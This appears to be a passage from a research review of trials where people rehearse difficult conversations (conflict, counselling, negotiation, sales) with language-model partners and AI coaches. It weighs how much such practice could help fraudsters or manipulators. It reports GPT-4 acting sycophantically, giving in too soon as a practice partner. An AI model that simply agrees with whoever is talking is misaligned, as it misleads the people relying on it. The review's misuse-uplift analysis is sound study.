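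Small improvements can add up over a long deception. In a made-up example, a fraudster needs 20 conversations and has a 5% chance of being found out in each. If the risks are independent, he gets through all 20 about 36% of the time. If practice cuts the risk to 4% per conversation, he succeeds 44% of the time. An improvement too small to find in most lie-detection experiments would produce about a fifth more successful frauds. Real risks are not independent, though. Trust may make later conversations safer, and one contradiction may make the target doubt everything that came before.

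The ceiling argument is therefore much weaker for long deceptions than for single lies, but rehearsal wouldn't necessarily make people better at them. A fraudster who writes to his victims can keep notes of what he has told them and take his time over each reply, so he gains little from being able to lie quickly or sound calm. Practice is more useful to someone who works by phone or face to face.

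A fraudster also needs more than to be believed. However convincing he is, a relative or a bank may step in. A victim who believes him may still refuse to send money, so the fraudster must be persuasive too, and people seem to differ surprisingly little in how persuasive they are.

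## Trials of rehearsal with a simulated partner

A chatbot can act as a practice partner, which someone planning a lie or drilling it on a keyboard lacks. Since 2023, researchers have run trials in which people rehearse with a language model and then have a test conversation. These trials teach benign skills, such as calming an angry colleague or comforting someone whose parent has died. But manipulators also need to win trust and keep a wary person talking, so it matters whether people can learn to do this from software.

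### A partner that doesn't give in

Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Rehearsal*, wanted to teach people to settle arguments by practising with OpenAI's GPT-4. When they simply told GPT-4 to play the other side, it gave in too soon, offering solutions early in the conversation even if the user had made no attempt to settle anything. Shaikh and colleagues blame the way developers train such models to follow instructions, which also makes them sycophantic, or quick to agree with whoever is talking to them. A learner who opened with threats could therefore come away believing that threats work.

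Their remedy uses a theory of conflict that sorts what people say into eight kinds of move. Four are cooperative: discussing what each side wants or needs ("interests"), expressing positive expectations, making proposals and making concessions. Two are competitive: appealing to rules and norms ("rights"), and threatening or coercing ("power"). The remaining two, stating facts and discussing procedure, are neutral. Each time the user sends a message, the system goes through these steps:

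1. It gives GPT-4 the background to the dispute and the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4 decides which kind of move the user has just made, and drafts alternative messages that make different moves.
3. For the user's own message and for each alternative, GPT-4 chooses which kind of move the other person would make in reply, and only then writes the reply.
4. GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 5, where 1 means the conflict is most likely to escalate. Every conversation starts at 1, and the scores become part of the record that shapes later replies.

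The user sees each alternative's score and can preview how the other person would react to it, so the practice includes feedback.

To find out which steps mattered, two of the researchers ranked replies from four versions of the system without knowing which version wrote each reply. They ranked the full system highest. The version that chose moves but kept no scores still gave in too easily, while the one that kept scores but didn't choose moves stayed angry almost regardless of what the user did. The plain model did about as well as the full system in the first three turns of a conversation and fell far behind only towards the end. Someone who tries a chatbot for a minute or two might therefore not notice that it is a poor partner.

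GPT-4 is now an old model, but the problem remains. *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes later practice partners from the same research group. Experts wrote rules for them, such as not disclosing too much at the start, and the system checks every reply against the rules and replaces any that breaks one. The group still finds that building a good partner for a new purpose takes careful work by specialists, which a fundraiser or a fraudster practising at home would usually have to do without.

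### Twenty-five minutes of arguing

Shaikh and colleagues then recruited 40 people online to test the system. Everyone watched a four-minute video about the eight moves and received a list with definitions and examples. Half then went straight to the test, while the other half could first practise with the system on three disputes. Training lasted no more than 25 minutes for anyone.

In the test, each participant argued by text with one of the researchers over a dispute that was new to the participant, sending ten messages and receiving ten. Participants had no help and knew they were dealing with a real person. The researcher did not know which participants had practised.

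| Average number of moves in the test | Practised | Video and list only |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Proposals | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Threats and coercion | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Rules and rights | about 0 | 0.5 |

These differences are large, with a Cohen's d, calculated from the published test statistics, of about 1.2 for interests and 0.7 for threats. The evidence is much firmer for the cooperative moves (p < 0.001) than for threats (p = 0.028). The researchers tested all eight kinds of move, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the one for threats about a fifth of the time.

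People who practised had learned to use the strategies, but they did not clearly know more about the theory than the control group. They scored 13.8 out of 20 on a theory quiz, against 11.3 for the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One person in the control group said the strategies were easy to read about but much harder to carry out.

However, the control group had nobody to practise with. The benefit could have come from the simulated partner, from the scored alternatives, or just from spending longer on the subject, and a friend with the same list might have done as well as GPT-4. In the test, the researcher followed rules drawn from the theory taught in the training, opening with hostility, retaliating against threats and softening only after repeated cooperative moves. This kept the test consistent, but a real colleague might react differently. Shaikh and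 colleagues also counted the moves people made rather than the arguments they settled.

Two of the people who practised used only one interests move in the test, although both had done well on the quiz. One of them explained that the other person had been rude, and they had not wanted that person to get their way. People can learn a technique through practice and then choose not to use it, though a swindler is less likely to hold back out of pride.

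### Practice with and without feedback

The Rehearsal trial could not separate the effect of practice from that of feedback. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, using CARE, a system in which a model plays someone seeking mental health support. They recruited 94 people in the US and Britain who had some interest in counselling but less than a year's experience.

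Each session took 75 minutes. After a short tutorial, everyone counselled a simulated patient by text for 10 minutes, practised on a second patient for 20 minutes, and counselled a third for another 10. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could read an AI coach's comments on each message they sent. The comments covered the message's strengths and weaknesses, what it should have achieved, and a suggested rewording.

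Software then labelled the messages from the first and third conversations. "Reflections" are statements that say back to the patient something they have expressed. The table gives the change in the share of messages, in percentage points, with Cohen's d in brackets.

| | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | -9.6 (-0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72) |
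| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Poor suggestions | -5.9 (-0.39) | -5.5 (-0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

In the trial, feedback made a large difference to empathy. People who got feedback improved significantly in reflections and questions, and people who only practised did not. But the difference between the two groups was not significant for either skill, so the trial doesn't show that feedback caused those gains.

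Louie and colleagues offer two explanations for why people who only practised became less empathic. The first is that these people adapted to the simulated patients. Experts had written the patients to be sceptical of advice, and both groups learned to give bad advice less often. But the patients responded the same way whether or not the counsellor was empathic, so participants had no reason to keep making the effort. The second is that the third patient was less open about feelings, which led people to ask for information instead of responding to emotion.

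If the second explanation is right, practice may not have caused all of the decline. Everyone met the three patients in the same order, so a harder final patient could have lowered the scores even if nobody's skill had changed. Both groups met the same final patient, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them. The evidence that feedback helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that practice alone did harm.

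The first explanation matters more for persuasion. Learners will attend to the things a simulated partner reacts to realistically and neglect the things it doesn't. If a simulated donor gives way under pressure but ignores friendliness, people who practise on it will learn to push. One participant in the CARE trial complained that the patient kept politely refusing every suggestion, whereas many real people would have called a suggestion a good idea just to end the discussion. A fundraiser training with such a partner would get no practice at telling a real yes from a polite one.

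People who only practised also tended to rely on what they already believed. When asked what they had done well in the final conversation, 48% of them mentioned their suggestions, compared with 14% of those who had received feedback. Some said they had reworded the same advice several times, hoping the patient would accept it.

Their confidence in skills such as listening and asking open questions still rose, by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale. Relative to their actual performance, they went from underrating these skills to slightly overrating them. The added confidence might help a deceiver somewhat, because listeners tend to mistake incompetence for dishonesty. But someone who feels better prepared after practising with a chatbot may have gained only confidence.

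The feedback seems to have worked partly by example. The more often the coach's suggested wording showed strong empathy, the more empathy the learner showed in the final conversation, even after adjusting for the learner's initial level of empathy. There was no such link for reflections or questions. In the research on interviewing children, too, seeing good and bad examples appeared to help more than comments did.

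The coach and the scoring software were trained on the same transcripts, which counselling supervisors had annotated. People may therefore have scored higher partly because they had learned to write the kind of messages the coach recommended. The software's labels matched those of a panel of three experts on 78% to 94% of messages, depending on the skill. The final conversation was also with a simulated patient and came straight after the practice, and every group used AI.

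### Feedback over a five-week course

A single session may understate the effect of feedback. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, added a spoken version of CARE to a course for 25 doctoral students of psychotherapy. For five weeks, the program randomly chose one of four kinds of review after each practice conversation. The review came with or without AI feedback, and asked the student to reflect on either particular lines or the whole session.

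Students rated comparing their own lines with the AI's suggestions as the most useful kind of review, at 5.9 out of 7 on average, against 4.6 for looking back on the whole session without feedback. But in the next practice conversation after making this comparison, they asked fewer strong questions, and their empathy and reflections did not change significantly.

The researchers suggest that students were trying out techniques that the software did not measure. This is plausible, because the course had moved on to harder subjects and students complained that the feedback kept returning to basic listening skills. The fall in questions is also only just significant, and a software fault affected almost half of the sessions that should have ended with reflection on the whole conversation. Even so, students' ratings clearly can't replace a measure of skill, and many studies of AI practice partners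 report little else.

*FaciliTrain* (2026) reports a contrary result from a pilot study in which people practised leading group discussions with simulated participants. Those who got AI feedback learned techniques about as well as those who practised by themselves. A pilot is weak evidence of no difference, but this one suggests that AI feedback does not always help.

### A trial large enough to compare kinds of help

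*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. The 968 participants roughly matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. On a website called Lend an Ear, each had three four-minute text conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which played someone with a serious problem, such as losing a job or a parent.

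One group only practised. A second also watched two videos by a communication expert, totalling 92 seconds. A third received comments from an AI coach after a conversation and could ask it questions, and a fourth had both the coach and the videos. GPT-4o then rated every conversation on six behaviours. It gave credit for encouraging the other person to say more, validating their feelings and showing understanding, and took points off for giving unrequested advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings.

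Kumar and colleagues compared each person's first conversation with the average of the next two and counted how many people improved by more than measurement error.

| Group | Reliably improved | Reliably declined | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | 2.9% | 1.6% | (comparison group) |
| With videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| With AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 |
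| With both | 26.3% | 0.4% | 1.26 |

About 2.5% of people would pass the test for reliable improvement by chance, so the 2.9% in the first group is what one would expect if practice alone did nothing. But the practice was very short, and people might discover more for themselves over several weeks.

The results for the videos matter more for the question of uplift. Someone with no other help would gain 0.98 standard deviations from the coach. But the videos were on TikTok, where anyone could watch them, and achieved more than half as much in a minute and a half. Someone who would otherwise have watched them would therefore gain about 0.43 from using the coach instead. The videos were just as good as the coach at stopping people from giving unsolicited advice. The coach did more to make people take up new habits, and its effect on encouraging the other person to talk was about three times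 as large as the videos'.

#### What human readers thought

GPT-4o had played the troubled person, coached the participants and marked their work, using the same list of six behaviours for coaching and marking. High marks could therefore mean only that people had learned which behaviours earned them. To check this, Kumar and colleagues recruited another 150 people, showed each of them ten pairs of conversations, and asked which conversation in each pair would make someone with a problem feel more heard.

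When GPT-4o's scores for the two conversations differed by one point, people picked the higher-scoring one 51% of the time, no better than guessing. They picked it 73% of the time when the difference was five points and 93% when it was ten, so the scores reflect something that people value.

The coach raised the AI marker's scores by an average of 2.9 points, a whole standard deviation. According to Kumar and colleagues, this means that an independent observer would prefer the conversation after training about two-thirds of the time, which looks too high. The curve they fitted to human readers' choices gives 51% for a difference of one point and 65% for five, which puts a difference of 2.9 points at about 58%, only 8 percentage points above chance.

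Even this estimate is indirect, because the readers judged conversations from across the range of scores and did not specifically compare coached people with uncoached ones, or the same person before and after coaching. The readers were also onlookers, and nobody with a real problem received any of the messages.

#### Feeling empathy and showing it

People's descriptions of their own empathy were almost unrelated to how empathically they wrote. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o rated 9% as having done so effectively. Kumar and colleagues conclude that expressing empathy is a skill separate from feeling it, and that it consists of conventional moves people can learn.

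They see this as good news for kind people who don't know what to say. It also suggests that people can learn to sound caring without caring, and nothing the coach taught depended on the learner being sincere. The trial did not test this, since none of the participants had a reason to fake concern, and questionnaires about one's own empathy are a crude measure of feeling.

The coached participants didn't start to write like a chatbot. They used one of the coach's recommended phrases in full in only about 1% of conversations, although roughly a quarter contained at least three consecutive words from one. Software that detects AI-written text flagged 6% of a sample of conversations by people who had the coach, and 14% of those by people who had only practised. Each sample had 50 conversations, so the difference may well be chance. The result still fits the expectation that rehearsal leaves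 little trace. A dating site that screens for AI-written messages would not be especially likely to flag someone who had practised beforehand and then written every word himself.

### Trials with a human at the test

CARE and Lend an Ear both tested people on another simulated partner, so neither shows that the skill carried over to humans. *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, published in October 2026, provides better evidence on this question. Haut, Hasan and colleagues randomly assigned 51 clinicians and students to spend 30 minutes either practising with a virtual patient called SOPHIE or reading about the same skills. SOPHIE appears on a video call as a 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer. After each of three exercises, learners get comments on what went well, what they missed and how to phrase things better.

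Before and after the training, everyone talked by video to an actor playing a cancer patient. The actors scored them without knowing their group. Four other raters watched the recordings without knowing the group or which conversation came first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the people who had practised improved by 0.09 more than the readers (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). They did better at responding to emotion, explaining the outlook clearly and involving the patient in decisions.

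Both groups spent equal time on the same material, so extra study can't explain the result, though it might explain the result of the Rehearsal trial. The trial doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of feedback, and it tested participants immediately after the training. SOPHIE used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model even older than GPT-4, but a more rigid program kept the conversation on course by supplying templates for many of SOPHIE's replies. Evidently, a practice partner doesn't need an advanced model if the rest of the system is good enough.

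Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, found no clear benefit from practice over a longer period. They randomly divided 50 British medical students into two groups. Both took the usual course, including practice and feedback from instructors. For the last three months of the academic year, one group, of 22 students, also had access to SimPatient, a chatbot that plays patients, and was asked to complete at least ten sessions of 20 minutes or more. Examiners scored all the students' communication in practical exams a year apart, the second at the end of the training. The SimPatient group improved somewhat more, but the difference was not significant.

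With so few students, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect than in the SOPHIE trial. The version of SimPatient the students used did not assess them; the developers added that feature later. And the control group already had human teachers, so the trial measured what a chatbot adds to good training. This is close to a measure of uplift for a learner with such teachers, but we can infer little from it about someone whose only alternative is a manual.

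Direct comparisons between AI patients and human partners have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite a trial of 56 students in which those who practised with a GPT-based patient scored 87 in a practical exam, against 74 for those who did conventional role play. They also cite *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 378 students in which practice with actors led to higher self-rated skills than practice with an AI patient. The second study is much larger, but self-ratings are poor evidence of skill, as the results from CARE and Lend an Ear show.

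Actors and examiners are real people, but they don't bring problems of their own to the conversation. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of research in dental education, found no study that had followed learners from AI practice to their work with actual patients. The trials described here don't either.

### From better moves to better results

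The five trials differ in what they compared and how they judged success.

| Trial | Compared with | Practice time | Partner at the test | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues (Rehearsal) | Video and list, no practice | Up to 25 minutes, including study | Researcher, by text | Moves, counted by researchers |
| Louie and colleagues (CARE) | Practice without feedback | 20 minutes | AI, by text | Moves, labelled by software |
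| Kumar and colleagues (Lend an Ear) | Practice alone | Three 4-minute chats | AI, by text | Six behaviours, rated by AI; choices of human readers |
| Haut and colleagues (SOPHIE) | Reading | 30 minutes | Actor, by video | Ratings by actors |
| Wang and colleagues (SimPatient) | Usual course with human teachers | At least 200 minutes requested | Practical exam | Examiners' marks |

All of the trials judged how people conducted the conversation, but none measured whether it achieved its purpose, such as getting a patient to follow advice or feel less lonely a week later. In the interviews with real children, better questions did not clearly bring out more of the truth. Similarly, a fundraiser could become a noticeably better listener without collecting more money.

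The trials also tested people straight after training or at the end of a course. Skills that last an hour would be of some use to someone about to have one difficult conversation, but much less to someone who needs to influence people for months, unless they kept practising.

It is unclear how far the results depend on expert help. CARE's coach learned from transcripts that supervisors had annotated. Lend an Ear's coach was an ordinary GPT-4o with written instructions based on published research and one author's experience. That approach is much easier to copy, at least where good research exists on what makes a conversation go well. Diyi Yang of Stanford is an author of the Rehearsal, CARE and Lend an Ear papers, so the three are not independent confirmations of the same idea. SOPHIE comes from a separate team.

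Most of the people on the other side in these trials also wanted the conversation to go well. A patient hopes that the counsellor will understand, and a grieving person hopes for comfort. Even the angry researcher in the Rehearsal trial had instructions to soften in response to the right moves. A buyer haggling over a price, or a stranger who suspects a swindle, gains by holding out, and practice in sympathetic listening may not be enough to persuade either of them.

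## Negotiation and sales training with AI feedback

Bargaining is closer to manipulation than counselling is, because the learner wants something the other person would rather keep. When two people haggle over a used car, for example, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. Selling is often similar, since many customers would prefer to end the call. Both also have an obvious measure of success, either the price agreed or the sales made.

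### A coach for haggling

Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, describe a system in which GPT-4 plays a seller and an AI coach then reviews how the buyer did. They recorded 40 usable negotiations between business students and, with advice from experts, listed eight mistakes. Two concern preparation: choosing the wrong maximum price and a poor target price. The other six concern the conversation: skipping the small talk, letting the seller name the first price, opening too high, raising an offer too far, giving no reason for an offer, and closing badly.

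ACE uses GPT-4 to pick out the offer in each message, then checks the offer with a formula. A buyer who hopes to pay $12,000 and speaks first should open at $10,800 or less, which is 90% of the target. If the seller has already asked for $14,000, the buyer should offer no more than $10,000, so that the midpoint between the two offers is no higher than the target. To find mistakes in language, a model compares each message with a definition of the mistake. The coach then explains what was wrong, guided by examples from negotiation teachers, and rewrites the message.

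On 26 conversations that Shea and colleagues set aside for testing, ACE's labels matched human ones at least 90% of the time for every mistake in the conversation. This overstates the system's reliability, because one label can be far more common than the other. Recall, the share of relevant cases a system finds, was only 0.53 for closing and 0.63 for giving reasons.

Some of the advice has little to do with honesty. ACE accepts any reasoning that supports a price, so a buyer who invents a rival offer would pass the check. Under its rules, a good close praises the seller's bargaining or emphasizes the buyer's own concessions, and never hints that the buyer got the better deal. Negotiation courses openly teach such tactics, and few people would call them fraud, but they do involve managing what the other person believes.

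#### The trial

Shea and colleagues tested ACE on 374 people recruited online. Everyone negotiated twice as the buyer, first for a used car and then for a summer sublet, so facts learned about cars would not help the second time. After the first negotiation, one group received ACE's feedback. A second group received comments from GPT-4 that were more general than ACE's, produced by a method that earlier researchers had used to improve AI negotiators. The third group received no feedback.

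| | ACE feedback | General AI feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 119 | 129 | 126 |
| Average price, used car (before feedback) | $12,891 | $12,889 | $12,948 |
| Average price, summer sublet (after feedback) | $7,528 | $7,751 | $7,827 |

People who had ACE's feedback paid $299, or almost 4%, less for the sublet than people who had none. Shea and colleagues report that the ACE group improved between its two negotiations, with a Cohen's d of 0.38. Comparing the two groups' sublet prices gives a d of about 0.54, which means the average buyer coached by ACE did better than roughly 70% of those without feedback.

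The general comments did not significantly improve people's results, although the same method improves AI negotiators' results. So researchers who tested a coaching method only on simulated learners could choose one that doesn't help humans. People practising at home don't have a business school's list of mistakes and might get feedback closer to the general comments, although a current model might supply a good list of its own.

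Participants could hardly tell whether the feedback had worked. All three groups rated their own improvement highly, averaging 4.34 with ACE, 4.19 with general comments and 4.17 with no feedback, and the differences were not significant.

#### Beating a bot

The second negotiation was also against the bot. Without adjustment, GPT-4 had shared too much information and dropped too readily to its lowest acceptable price. Shea and colleagues fixed this by giving it a false minimum, which they moved towards the true one over several turns. A participant who kept talking could therefore get a lower price. People who had received ACE's feedback did negotiate for longer the second time, and Shea and colleagues treat this persistence as a sign of skill. It may be, but a real landlord with other applicants might have stopped replying.

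The gain from ACE is therefore good evidence that specific feedback changes how people bargain, but much weaker evidence that they would save 4% with a human seller. Shea and colleagues also acknowledge that ACE's advice follows American customs, so it might fail or even offend elsewhere.

### A coach against a handbook

*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared AI coaching with reading a handbook, whereas none of ACE's comparison groups had a textbook to read. The study randomly assigned 267 people to one of three ways of preparing to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. About half used Trucey, an AI coach that gives advice based on negotiation theory and then plays the boss, with a personality modelled on the participant's real supervisor. A quarter used ChatGPT, and a quarter read a handbook covering the same theory.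 All three groups spent the same amount of time preparing.

Psychological empowerment, which includes feeling competent and influential at work, rose most among handbook readers. Their scores increased by 0.26 points, compared with 0.04 in each AI group (d = 0.40 for the handbook versus Trucey). People also found the handbook easier to use than Trucey. Fear of negotiating fell most with Trucey, but its advantage was negligible over the handbook (d = 0.08) and not quite significant over ChatGPT on a two-sided test (d = 0.27).

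In separate interviews with 15 people, some said that the AI's advice was wordy and fragmented, while they could go back over the handbook at their own pace. They did value the chance to rehearse.

However, nobody in this experiment negotiated afterwards. People who feel ready may still bargain badly, and in the SOPHIE trial, practice beat reading when actors judged the result. The handbook's success does show that a free document can match or beat a chatbot at making people feel prepared, so researchers should not credit a chatbot with confidence that people could have got from reading.

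### Feedback on real calls

AI can train salespeople by playing a customer they can rehearse with, or by reviewing their conversations with real customers and reporting what went wrong. The second method provides both practice on real people and an explanation of each mistake, which the earlier research suggested a learner needs. It also removes the doubt about whether a simulated customer is realistic, but any harm from the learner's mistakes falls on real customers.

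The strongest evidence on the second kind comes from *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021), which reports three field experiments at two financial technology companies. The experiments took place before modern chatbots existed. The AI analysed recordings of agents' calls, and the agents never practised with it.

In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned an AI or human coach to each of 429 agents who were selling personal loans to existing bank customers. According to Griffith and Mangla's *Coaching with AI in Customer-Facing Roles*, the agents got an email every morning with excerpts from the previous day's calls, the mistakes in them and suggested corrections. Agents in the middle of the sales rankings sold more with an AI coach than with a human one, while those at the bottom and the top gained little from having the AI coach instead.

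These results are stronger evidence than any simulation score because the customers were real and could refuse. The comparison was also demanding, since the AI was up against a human coach doing the same job. But because the experiment compared one kind of coaching with another, it can't show how much either would help someone who would otherwise have none, as a lone fraudster probably would.

#### A trainer who sees every call

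Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a gentler version of the same idea. At a large European financial company, 147 call centre agents each met a personal trainer for 30 to 60 minutes about every two weeks. Trainers used to review three calls per agent before each session. In 2023 the company gave the trainers data on every call, including how long agents spoke, how long they kept callers on hold, which topics slowed them down and how often they used filler words such as "um" or hedges such as "maybe".

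This AI sorted calls into categories the company had fixed in advance, and was not generative. Trainers decided what to pass on to agents, who did not practise with the AI or have direct access to its data.

The company introduced the data in two teams in May, two more in July and a fifth in November. Fouarge and colleagues compared changes in each team with changes in teams that did not yet have the data. Their preferred estimate is that calls became 60 seconds, or about 9%, shorter, while other methods gave 11% and 14%. The 9% estimate is close to the 8.5% by which live AI assistance shortened customer-service chats in a study they cite. Trainers using AI data between calls may therefore save about as much time as an AI that prompts agents during calls.

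Customers' ratings rose by about 5%, so agents do not seem to have saved time by being curt. But the increase was only marginally significant, and customers rated only about 7% of calls.

The study was not a randomised trial. The company said it chose the order of the teams for no particular reason, and agents couldn't choose when to join. But there were only four treated teams, each with its own trainer, so anything else that changed in them at about the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Many agents in the fifth team were veterans who had left the standard training programme, although excluding them gave similar results.

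Only part of what the agents learned is relevant to influence. Of the 60 seconds saved, about 32 came from talking less and 23 from putting callers on hold less. Agents used holds to look something up or ask a colleague, so much of the improvement was probably better knowledge of pensions. Experienced agents also changed how they spoke. The share of their calls containing filler words fell by 5 percentage points, and the share containing hedges fell by about 4. More fluent agents might be more persuasive, but these callers had rung up for help and needed no persuading, and the study did not measure whether they believed or trusted the agents more.

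### Who gains most

The two workplace studies' findings seem to conflict on who benefits most. At the loan company, the AI coach helped middle-ranked agents most. At the European call centre, calls became 17% shorter for agents with less than four months' experience, but only 7% shorter for the rest.

Luo and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern at the loan company. The weakest agents, generally new recruits or interns, had information overload because the AI found more mistakes than they could deal with. The best agents disliked taking advice from a machine, so they learned less from it.

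In *Coaching Sales Agents?*, Luo and colleagues summarise two further experiments, which support the first explanation and show a way around both problems. In one, a version of the AI coach that gave less feedback substantially improved the performance of 100 low-ranked agents. The other randomly assigned 451 low- and high-ranked agents to an AI coach, a human coach, or a human coach who passed on the AI's findings. The combination worked best for both groups, and the low-ranked agents gained more from it.

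In this experiment, debt collection agents phoned people who had fallen behind on their loans. These borrowers have a strong reason to resist, so the setting is a closer parallel to manipulation than most of the training in this field. The AI sent its advice by email, while human coaches met agents in person, whether or not they worked with AI. Talking face to face may therefore explain some of the human coaches' advantage over the AI alone, but it can't explain why coaches working with AI did better than those working without it.

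The third experiment also helps reconcile the two studies. At the European call centre, every agent received the AI's feedback through a human trainer, and beginners gained most, as the low-ranked debt collectors did. AI feedback seems to help beginners when somebody selects what they need to hear. Someone practising alone has nobody to do this, although they can ask a chatbot to raise one problem at a time. A fraudster who works in a group may have a more experienced colleague who can do it. No study has tested whether a chatbot can select feedback as well as a person can.

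Personality may matter too. *Not My Truce* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) divided the 267 people from the Trucey experiment into three personality types. Outgoing, conscientious and emotionally stable people gained most from the handbook. Reserved people who were less open to new experiences felt more capable after using Trucey than after using ordinary ChatGPT. Anxious people who were also less agreeable and less conscientious gained little from any of the three. These results are tentative, because dividing each of the three groups by personality type leaves few people in each combination, and the study again measured how people felt rather than what deals they made.

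### Practising on simulated customers

Students and sales staff already rehearse with chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that business students can practise negotiating against AI characters, which offer a wider range of opponents than classmates do. Companies also sell AI role play to sales departments, and much of the published support for it is marketing.

Training magazine's *Why AI-Powered Role Play Belongs in Sales Enablement* says that AI role play works, citing the meta-analysis by Jiang and colleagues, which covered only medical and nursing education. SalesTechStar's *SalesHood Research Reveals Why Standalone AI Role Play Falls Short* reports a 38% improvement in skill across more than 34,000 coaching sessions. SalesHood sells sales-training software, and the article argues that customers need continuous coaching systems as well as role play. Even if the figure is right, an average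 across sessions doesn't show how much the same people would have improved with ordinary training or more time in the job.

No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether practice with simulated customers increases real sales. The trials now under way test AI assistance on the job instead. *The Impact of Generative AI on Employee Performance* (Wu and Xu, 2025) is a registered trial with about 500 sales counsellors at a Chinese education company. A third of them would get extra encouragement to use generative AI in their daily work, and the outcome is whether parents keep paying for lessons.

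A larger trial, registered by Bloom and Moore (2026) as *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, covers thousands of sales and support staff at a technology company. Some have AI tools that assist them live by listening to calls and making suggestions. Bloom and Moore plan to measure sales won and later learning, and to check whether any gain comes from workers improving or from weaker ones leaving. A sales team's average rises when its worst members quit, even if nobody has learned anything. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026.

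Even if feedback on real calls works, feedback on simulated calls may not, because simulated customers behave differently in a way that matters for selling. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the first part of a real conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared that with the customer's actual message.

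The model was quite good at imitating people who went on to buy. But among those who did not buy, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 14% of the simulated ones. Real customers would say they were busy and stop replying, while simulated ones tended to ask about the price. After a sales pitch, simulated customers appeared to be weighing up the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient did not solve the problem, because it then became too reluctant when playing buyers.

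A salesperson who practised with such a customer would learn that pressing on usually keeps the conversation going, but real people more often end the conversation when pressed. A swindler trained this way might therefore lose victims whom a more patient approach would have kept. The evidence comes from one company, whose customers were dealing with an AI and might respond differently to a person.

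*Sell More, Play Less* (2026) reports that ordinary models playing customers are too wordy and formal, and sometimes slip out of the role. The researchers trained a model on more than 8,000 annotated sales conversations and then on corrected examples of these faults, which made it much better at staying in character. A company that records its calls could train a model the same way.

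## How closely a chatbot stands in for a real person

In the matchmaking study, simulated customers kept considering the offer when real ones had stopped replying. Researchers have also compared simulated people with real ones in several other settings, including customer service, web search and arguments on Reddit. Most of these researchers want to know whether a model can replace human participants in tests of AI systems, but their results also suggest what a person would learn from practising with one.

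### Two ways to learn the wrong lesson

In an invented example, 10 in 100 real strangers give when a fundraiser asks vaguely, and 20 in 100 give when she explains what the money will buy. If a simulated donor agrees to the vague request 80 times in 100 and to the specific one 90 times, it is far too agreeable. She has little reason to improve the vague request, because it usually works. Another simulated donor might agree to either request 15 times in 100. That matches the real average across the two requests, but practising on this donor would not show her which request works better.

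A simulation can be wrong about how often people give in, about how much their answer depends on what the learner does, or about both.

An experiment with AI learners shows that practice with an unrealistic partner can fail to carry over to real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small AI assistant in conversations with simulated users. One copy practised with an ordinary model playing the user, and another with a model that had extra training on messages from real people. Afterwards, 283 people compared the assistants. The copy that practised with the ordinary model had learned to score better with that partner, but people preferred it to the untrained original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the copy with the more realistic partner 58% of the time.

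The loss is probably smaller for human learners. An AI in training has many conversations and can adapt to any quirk in its partner, while a person has a lifetime of experience with real people and may notice when a chatbot doesn't behave like one. But in the trial by Louie and colleagues, novices who practised without feedback became less empathic, possibly because their simulated patients did not respond to empathy.

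### Customers who cooperate too much

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 models played the same customers in 165 tasks, such as returning an order or changing a flight. All dealt with the same AI service agent. The table compares the people with one of the models, GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
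|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to tell the agent everything at the start, and one model gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did. Real customers sometimes got angry and accused the agent of being unreasonable, while simulated ones politely tried something else. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

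Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into a score from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

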